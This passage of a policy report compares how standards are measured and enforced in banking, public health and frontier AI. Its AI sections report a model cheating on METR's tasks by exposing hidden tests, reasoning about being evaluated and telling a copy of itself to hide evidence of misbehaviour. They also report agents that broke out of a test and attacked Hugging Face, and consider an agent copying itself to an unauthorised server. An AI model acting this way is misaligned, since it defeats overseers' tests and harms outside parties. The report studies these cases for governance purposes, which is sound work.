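If a bank's capital drops below its requirement, the rules automatically limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, and the limits tighten as the shortfall grows. They apply without the Federal Reserve having to persuade anyone that the bank is in trouble.

#### The dispute over publishing the models

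The Federal Reserve's stress test models determine how much capital a bank has to hold, but banks couldn't see them in full. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, changing the estimated loss by half a percentage point of those assets changes the capital requirement by $5 billion. In December 2024 banking groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it was violating the law on how agencies make rules. They said in a statement, reproduced in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, that flawed and secret models made capital requirements volatile and raised the cost of credit. The two sides paused the case in May 2025 after the Federal Reserve promised to disclose the models, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

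Two proposals followed in October 2025 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). One would open the models, any important change to them, and each year's scenarios to public comment. The other asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios. A Federal Reserve staff memo (2025) lists equations, variables and coefficients among the things the Fed would publish. The board voted 6–1 to seek comments, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*.

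Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, large swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process". But if banks can see how the models work, they may be able to "game the result" and lower their requirements. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* also reports this concern. If a model applied the same 5% loss rate to every office loan of a certain size, a bank could replace its safest loans of that size with riskier ones that pay more interest, without raising its estimated losses. If many banks did this, they would all hold assets whose risk the model underestimated, and would lose money at the same time.

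Before 2008, a separate regulator set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, using a stress test it had published in detail as a regulation. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. Both faults led it to underestimate losses badly, and the government had to take over both companies in September 2008. The study is better evidence against leaving a model unchanged than against publishing it, but publishing a model can discourage updates, because an agency that has to consult on every change will make fewer changes.

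GARP (2026) reports that bank trade groups praised the publication of the scenarios but warned against leaving the Federal Reserve too much discretion over capital requirements. A test with no discretion would be fair in that any bank could predict its result, but it would also be much easier to prepare for, like an AI test whose questions are public. As a compromise, the Federal Reserve could publish the models but choose the recession without notice. Banks could then challenge a bad equation but would have to prepare for more than one kind of crisis.

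The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2026 test would mostly use the previous year's models while the board reviewed comments. The board also kept each bank's existing buffer through 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, so the 2026 results would not change how much capital banks have to hold.

#### What the tests missed

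Large banks have much more capital than they did before 2008, and all 22 that took the 2025 stress test stayed above the minimum capital requirement. Large banks also came through the COVID-19 recession, but governments and central banks supported the economy so heavily that the recession was a poor test of the banks' resilience.

A standard with a fixed number and an automatic penalty can miss disasters that its designers didn't anticipate. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money within days. It had grown quickly and wasn't due to take its first stress test until 2024. The test might not have helped, because the main scenarios of the time assumed falling interest rates and a test of capital doesn't show whether a bank can survive a run.

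### Public health before COVID-19

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has funded preparedness in state and local health departments since 2002, and some of its performance measures are as concrete as the NRC's. One is whether emergency response leaders report for duty within 60 minutes. Large metropolitan areas also have a target of getting antibiotics to their whole population within 48 hours of a decision to do so, for example after an anthrax attack.

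A drill can test part of the second target. If a city of 2 million needs 12 hours to open its distribution sites, it has 36 hours left and must serve about 56,000 people an hour. If one site serves 1,000 people an hour in a drill, the city would need 56 such sites. The drill is good evidence of what one site can do, but much weaker evidence that the city could staff all 56 at once.

The CDC developed its emergency preparedness measures with health departments and outside experts, and a 2006 law lets the government withhold part of a grant from a recipient that repeatedly fails to meet benchmarks. But the departments supply much of the data themselves, and the measures cover the first hours of an emergency better than the following months. COVID-19 required mass testing, spare hospital capacity and public cooperation for two years or more. One of the worst early failures was the CDC's distribution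 of faulty test kits in February 2020, which measuring how quickly state officials reported for duty would not have predicted.

#### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. With advice from an international panel of experts, they scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 140 questions about outbreak prevention, detection and response, health systems, commitment to international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand scored 54.0. The average was 40.2, and the three organizations concluded that no country was fully prepared.

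No government had agreed to the index, and countries faced no penalty for a low score. Researchers scored countries from public documents, so a country could earn points for a plan nobody had rehearsed. President Trump cited the American ranking at a press briefing in February 2020. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported about 2,500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, and New Zealand about 10.

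Two countries prove little, particularly when one is a remote group of islands that could close its borders, so researchers compared many more.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aitken, Chin and colleagues (2020), *Rethinking pandemic preparation* | Index scores with reported cases and deaths early in the pandemic | Countries with higher scores reported more of both |
| Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *PLOS ONE* | Index rankings with pandemic performance among OECD members, mostly rich countries | The index did not predict performance |
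| COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* | Preparedness scores with estimated infections and the share of infected people who died, in 177 countries to September 2021 | No meaningful link with either |
| Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health* | Index scores with excess deaths, adjusted for age | Countries with higher scores had lower mortality |

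The first result doesn't show that preparedness increases deaths, because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, and rich countries test more, record deaths more completely and have older populations, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. The 2022 study accounted for much of this by estimating unreported infections and adjusting death rates for age and other factors. It still found no meaningful link, but countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If the association were causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections.

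Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number a country would expect in normal times, which include COVID-19 deaths that doctors never recorded. Their result is the best evidence for the index. But some of them had worked on it, including Jennifer Nuzzo, one of its leaders, and they chose their method after earlier comparisons had gone badly for the index. They may still be right, but whether the index appears to predict deaths depends heavily on which deaths researchers count and how they adjust them, and it is too weak a predictor to use as a pass mark.

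*The U.S. and COVID-19* replied to critics of the index in April 2020. It argued that the index measures the tools a country has, not whether its leaders will use them. It also pointed out that the United States, though first overall, had serious gaps, such as ranking 175th of 195 for access to healthcare. This describes the index fairly, but if a country can come first and then fail because its leaders don't act, the index leaves out a large part of readiness, and the same argument could explain almost any bad outcome. The 2021 edition used revised questions, and the United States came first again, with a score of 75.9.

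A report for the NRC on the communities around nuclear plants proposed that regulators instead look first at how well local responders perform in drills, and examine plans and training only where performance fell short. The index had to start from plans because its developers could not make 195 countries hold the same drill.

### What the working standards share

The nuclear, electricity and banking standards have kept working, though with gaps, because someone can observe the result, a body has access to the evidence, and a known consequence follows. The CDC's measures only partly meet these conditions, and the index hardly meets them. Frontier AI is somewhere in between.

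| Standard | What someone can observe | Who can look | What follows from missing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear drills | Decisions in drills and real events | NRC inspectors, at least two of whom work at each plant | Extra inspection, then stronger measures |
| Grid reliability | Minutes to restore balance, distance from line to tree | Regional auditors | Compulsory repairs and possible penalties |
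| Bank stress tests | A bank's capital and loans, though models supply the losses | Federal Reserve staff | Limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses |
| CDC measures | Minutes for staff to report for duty | Largely the health departments themselves | Possible loss of part of a grant |
| Global Health Security Index | Published plans and data | Anyone, but only what is public | Nothing |
| Tests of AI network intrusion | Attacks completed on a simulated network | Testers whom the developer admits | Whatever the developer's own framework requires |

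Frontier AI has observable results for some dangers, such as network intrusion, but not for biological attacks. Access to frontier models is also partial, because outside testers such as UK AISI and METR work by invitation, whereas nuclear plants must accept resident inspectors. The European Commission, however, can demand access by law.

Frontier AI mostly lacks a fixed consequence tied to a common number. No law specifies what happens if a model completes, say, 20% of a set of attacks. The technology's immaturity only partly explains this, since the NRC based its 90% threshold on four years of patchy reports and a doubtful calculation, and its participation threshold on no data. It could do this because a white rating leads to an inspection rather than a shutdown, so a slightly wrong threshold does little damage.

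An AI regulator could start in the same way, with a rough threshold and a modest response when a developer misses it. It might require a developer to cut off a test agent within a minute in at least 90% of unannounced drills, and to host an outside inspection if it falls short. But the regulator shouldn't copy the 90% figure without considering whether it suits AI. If a nuclear plant's staff get one decision in ten wrong, the reactor is still designed to contain an accident, but a developer may have no other safeguard against the one agent in ten it fails to stop.

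## Accountability when safety or readiness cannot be measured

Even a rough threshold like the NRC's 90% requires a countable result. For some of the dangers that worry governments most, testers have no such result, or have a number they can't trust or can't publish. Congress had this problem with FEMA, as GAO found, and could hold the agency to little more than procedures and deadlines.

A developer or agency is accountable if somebody can demand an explanation from it, judge that explanation and impose a consequence. The explanation is harder to judge without a measurement, and how much harder depends on why the measurement is missing.

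| Why there is no usable number | Example | What an outsider can still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built a metric | Loss of control over an AI system | Who should have built one, and by when? |
| Models have outgrown the metric | METR's time horizon | Why weren't harder tasks ready? |
| The model may behave differently when tested | Cheating and concealment | What has the developer seen in everyday use? |
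| The number exists but is secret | The speed of Anthropic's progress | Who has seen it, and what did they conclude? |

### No metric for loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own, with possibly catastrophic results. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs are. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

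Suppose a developer discovers that an agent has copied itself to a server it had no permission to use. One developer might report this to the government within the hour, while another might treat it as a software bug. Neither would be breaking a rule if there is no agreed threshold for reporting.

An emergency trigger could be an event that an engineer can observe, such as an agent running on a machine that its operator didn't authorise, so nobody would need to measure how likely a catastrophe is. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition and detection criteria with developers and others. Until they do, governments bear much of the blame for a slow response, because they could settle both without any new science.

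### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, has a different problem. Models have become too capable for it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

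chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model should complete 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works on a task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks that agents complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

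*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks, re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are mostly around four months. These differences are large enough to change a policy. A horizon of 12 hours would grow in a year to about 39 hours at the seven-month rate and about 206 hours at the 89-day rate.

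To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Repeating the five tasks doesn't help much, because a model tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others.

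The uncertainty was already large below the limit. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

#### Three readings for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating, because METR (2026) got three very different results depending on how it counted the cheating attempts. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

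| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

Each way of handling cheating attempts is defensible but has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives a model credit for stealing an answer, though breaking into a test system is a skill that a security official would want to know about.

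Suppose a law required extra safeguards at a horizon of 30 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the threshold on the first estimate and over it on the other two. If the law applied whenever the interval reached 30 hours, the first two estimates would both trigger the safeguards, but neither would if the whole interval had to be above 30.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The conclusion was probably sensible, but it was an expert judgement that relied partly on the company's own numbers.

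#### Longer tasks and messier ones

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new measurement that METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

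Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models did worse on the tasks that require judgement. They designed AI evaluations, none of which METR staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that its agents succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person around two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from data like this that METR's chart badly overstates what models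 can do in real work.

Both figures may be right, but for different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with an answer that software can check, while real research has unclear goals and depends on what colleagues already know. Breaking into a network is closer to METR's tasks, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked. A threshold for automated research should rely more on records like OpenAI's, although the company that keeps them also decides how to count.

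METR is a non-profit and has no obligation to provide measurements. If a law relied on the time horizon, it would have to make someone responsible for building harder tasks before models reached the limit of the existing ones, and it would have to fund that work. Having two professionals attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, which at $300 an hour is nearly $1 million. If the time horizon doubled every four months, raising the limit from 16 to 32 hours would keep the measurement usable for four more months.

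### When the model may know it is being tested

Harder tasks don't help if a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. OpenAI also shared reports of internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI can catch clumsy cheating, it would probably also catch a more serious tendency, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have improved or learned to hide its misbehavior. A bad test result is therefore better evidence than a good one, and a rule that rewards developers when fewer lies are detected may reward them for training models to lie more carefully.

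According to METR, a traditional pre-release test can't settle the question, because outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems. It would be unfair to blame a tester with two weeks of access for missing deception. Outsiders can reasonably blame the developer if it refuses deep access, fails to monitor its models in daily use, or trains them in ways that encourage them to hide their reasoning.

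### A number that only insiders have seen

Anthropic's latest policy still sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the version in force since July 2026 measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

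In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached that point, and it invited METR to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks with internal test scores, training data and staff. METR's best estimate was that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

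The range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and even the central estimate is open to dispute. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast, which a strict reader of the policy could say isn't a doubling. Whether the threshold has been met also depends on how the previous year's pace compares with the fastest pace before AI was doing much of the work. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

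Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster, which is arguably a safety reason too. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

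Readers have to trust that METR read that evidence correctly, and METR has been careful about what its other work can support. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days in September, looking for dramatic acceleration. It did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold, and nobody outside Anthropic was responsible for doing so.

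Government secrecy raises the same difficulty, because the US cyber benchmark is classified and the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its assessments. Congress can at least require officials to explain a classified result in private, whereas Anthropic owes its explanation mostly to its own board and, now, its shareholders.

### How two developers decided without a clear number

OpenAI's definition of its Critical cyber level doesn't give a number either. It refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so someone has to decide how many are enough.

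On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened security controls. It designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

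The first step is a good example of acting before the evidence is complete, since OpenAI accepted a delay over a danger it hadn't confirmed. The second step was a judgement that OpenAI could probably have made a week earlier or later without breaking its framework. The company also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough for a release, so the highest level in its framework led to restrictions on access rather than a halt.

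Designating a model as Critical has one benefit for accountability. If someone later uses Astra in a serious attack, OpenAI can't claim it didn't know the model was dangerous. But this would also give a less scrupulous company a reason never to designate a model as Critical.

#### Anthropic's pause pledge

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dealt with uncertainty by removing that unconditional pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

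Anthropic said it replaced the pledge because its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. In place of the pledge, the company promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals on which it would grade itself.

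Critics accept some of this but dislike the result. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* the change showed that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic has a point about incentives. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause and the test is ambiguous, the staff who interpret it will be under pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. A softer consequence might make them more honest. But an outsider could catch Anthropic breaking the old pledge, because it would have been training a model without the safeguards it had promised. To show that Anthropic had broken the new one, an outsider would have to establish that it had a significant lead, which depends on rivals' unreleased models. The argument about competitors is a better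 reason for a rule that binds every developer than for letting each developer decide.

### What happens to rules when nobody can see the result

Regulators in older industries have faced the same choice. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator should usually set a performance standard if it can measure the result cheaply. If it can't, but companies are similar enough for one technology to suit them all, it can prescribe that technology. If neither condition holds, they favour rules that make each company analyse its own risks and plan for them.

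Much of frontier AI falls into the last group. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that a company may produce plans without serious effort if its interests differ from the public's. A food producer that poisons its customers soon loses them, but the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have dealt with the model's developer. Regulators would therefore need to inspect compliance with a process rule more closely for AI than for food.

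Regulators who cannot measure safety could still be tempted to write a performance standard and leave it vague. The political scientist Peter May studied such a case in his 2003 article on New Zealand's leaky buildings. In the early 1990s, the country replaced detailed construction rules with a performance-based code. Walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but builders could choose how. Private certifiers could compete with local councils to approve the work. Thousands of new homes then leaked and rotted.

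May argues that the looser regime left gaps in accountability. The old rules had specified what inspectors should check. Under the new code, builders could point to a certifier's approval of the design, and certifiers could say that the cladding had seemed likely to work. No one could tell whether it did until after several winters of rain, by which time many of the companies had closed. A law that requires AI developers to keep catastrophic risk "acceptable" would have the same weakness.

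Adding an auditor may not make a developer accountable when safety cannot be measured. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that when an activity is hard to inspect, auditors tend to check the organisation's system of controls instead. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors want. An auditor of a frontier developer could confirm that the safety committee met every month and signed every form, even if the committee was relying on a test that no longer worked.

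Power's book argues that a tendency exists but does not measure how often audits fail. Checking controls is sometimes the best anyone can do, and missing signatures can reveal neglect.

### Why elections don't fill the gap

In principle, voters could punish a government that failed to prepare for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) by comparing county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness.

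They also estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness. The $15 estimate is uncertain because it depends on how long the benefits last and whether the counties that received money were otherwise similar to those that didn't. Even if the true figure were $3, politicians would still have had the wrong incentive.

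Voters may have good reason to reward disaster relief but not preparedness. They can see relief, but when they see a new emergency centre, they can't easily tell whether it will save lives or was built because a well-connected contractor wanted the work. Preparedness goes unrewarded partly because voters have no measure of it. A minister who pays for AI emergency drills will have the same trouble, since nobody can point to an attack that the drills stopped. Publishing the results of the drills would at least give voters something to judge.

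### Whether anyone measures readiness for AI incidents

There doesn't appear to be a public measure of how ready any government is for a serious AI incident. The available material mostly lists gaps in readiness. Somani and colleagues found that governments lack a common framework for responding to a loss of control, and that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough to contain one.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, examines American readiness in three areas: knowing what AI systems can do, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. It concludes that the government is trying to catch up with a handful of companies that have most of the expertise. It recommends regular exercises with industry, contingency plans for particular scenarios, and a way to review incidents. These are all process duties, so a government could hold an exercise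 every quarter and still do badly in each one.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026 was a partial test. IFP, another American think tank, describes a hastily formed White House task force and an impromptu meeting between financial regulators and the heads of banks. Weeks after the release, CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

IFP estimates that the federal testing centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The centre had about $15 million, including a $10 million appropriation and a temporary loan. A budget gap is easy to check, but like FEMA's running total of grants, it measures government spending rather than capability.

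The CISA delay suggests a better kind of measure. A government could record how many days its cyber defenders wait for access to a new model that finds software flaws, or how many minutes it takes to reach someone at each developer who can shut an agent down. It could set targets for both without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. A bad result on either would show clearly that the country wasn't ready and whose job it was to fix the problem, though a good result wouldn't show that the country was ready.

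### Substitutes for a measurement

#### A cautious default

A regulator can decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposed such a rule for the higher risk levels in Anthropic's original policy. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before scaling it up or releasing it, apply a larger safety margin, and release the model in stages, starting with tightly controlled settings.

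Outsiders could then blame a developer for going ahead without evidence, even if no harm followed. This default is the strongest substitute on paper but the hardest to keep in force. If nobody knows how to produce the evidence, a temporary restriction becomes permanent, and the restricted company will press to have it removed. Anthropic's pause pledge was a voluntary default of this kind that lasted less than three years. Staged release is easier to sustain because each stage produces some evidence for the next, but a model that waits for a better opportunity to misbehave would look safe at every stage.

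#### Process duties

A process duty lets a regulator punish a developer for skipping a required step. The regulator can establish from records that the step was skipped, and needs no theory of how an AI catastrophe would happen. For example, if a law required a monthly shutdown drill and a developer held none from March to June, the developer would clearly have broken the law.

A developer can't be blamed under a duty to hold drills if it holds them and learns nothing. A regulator can reduce that problem by requiring a record of what the developer changed after each drill. If a year of drills led to no changes, an inspector can ask whether there was nothing to improve or the developer wasn't paying attention.

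#### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It helps accountability mainly because named people commit to specific claims, which others can later compare with what happened.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 shows both the value and the danger of safety cases. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record, and they had left many of the listed hazards unresolved. Although the safety case failed to protect the crew, Haddon-Cave was able to use it to identify the organisations and individuals responsible.

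AI developers are starting to write similar arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's evidence included a survey about how staff used the model, but METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

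METR could find these faults because Anthropic had written its reasoning down. But no rule required Anthropic to withdraw a model or correct the safety case. A safety case needs a reviewer who has the power to reject it and knows enough to recognise a bad argument even when it is well written.

#### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after a court finds it responsible. It doesn't require anyone to set a safety threshold in advance, and it gives the people who know most about a model a financial reason to be careful.

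Liability works least well for the worst outcomes. A victim has to show that the model contributed to an attack. In a negligence case, the victim also has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to define without an accepted standard. A developer also can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it would pay at most a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit would reflect at most a tenth of the harm. In New Zealand, many builders of leaky homes had gone out of business, which left councils and homeowners with much of the bill.

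Compulsory insurance helps with the second problem. American nuclear operators have to insure their reactors and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared fund. An AI insurer would still have to set a premium without a record of losses. Kasirzadeh suggests tying developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify their models' risk, which would penalise a company for rating a dangerous model too low. Someone would have to establish the true rating later, possibly from incidents.

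#### Incident records

A record of incidents shows what went wrong without anyone having to predict it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that had broken out of a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers.

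OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely source. That delay is a measure of readiness of a kind that governments and developers otherwise lack. A regulator could ask why it took so long, and could blame OpenAI much more severely if it took as long to identify the source of the next incident.

Incident records are much less useful for comparing companies. A developer that reports two incidents in a year may be safer than one that reports twelve, or it may have worse monitoring. Penalizing each report would encourage companies to stop looking for incidents. A long record of minor incidents also provides little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

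An inspector could measure how well a developer's monitoring works by planting harmless incidents without warning. If the developer detected 80 of 100 planted incidents and reported 8 real ones, the actual number of real incidents would be about 10 (8 ÷ 0.8). This estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to detect as planted ones, which is reasonable for accidents but much less so for an agent that is trying to hide.
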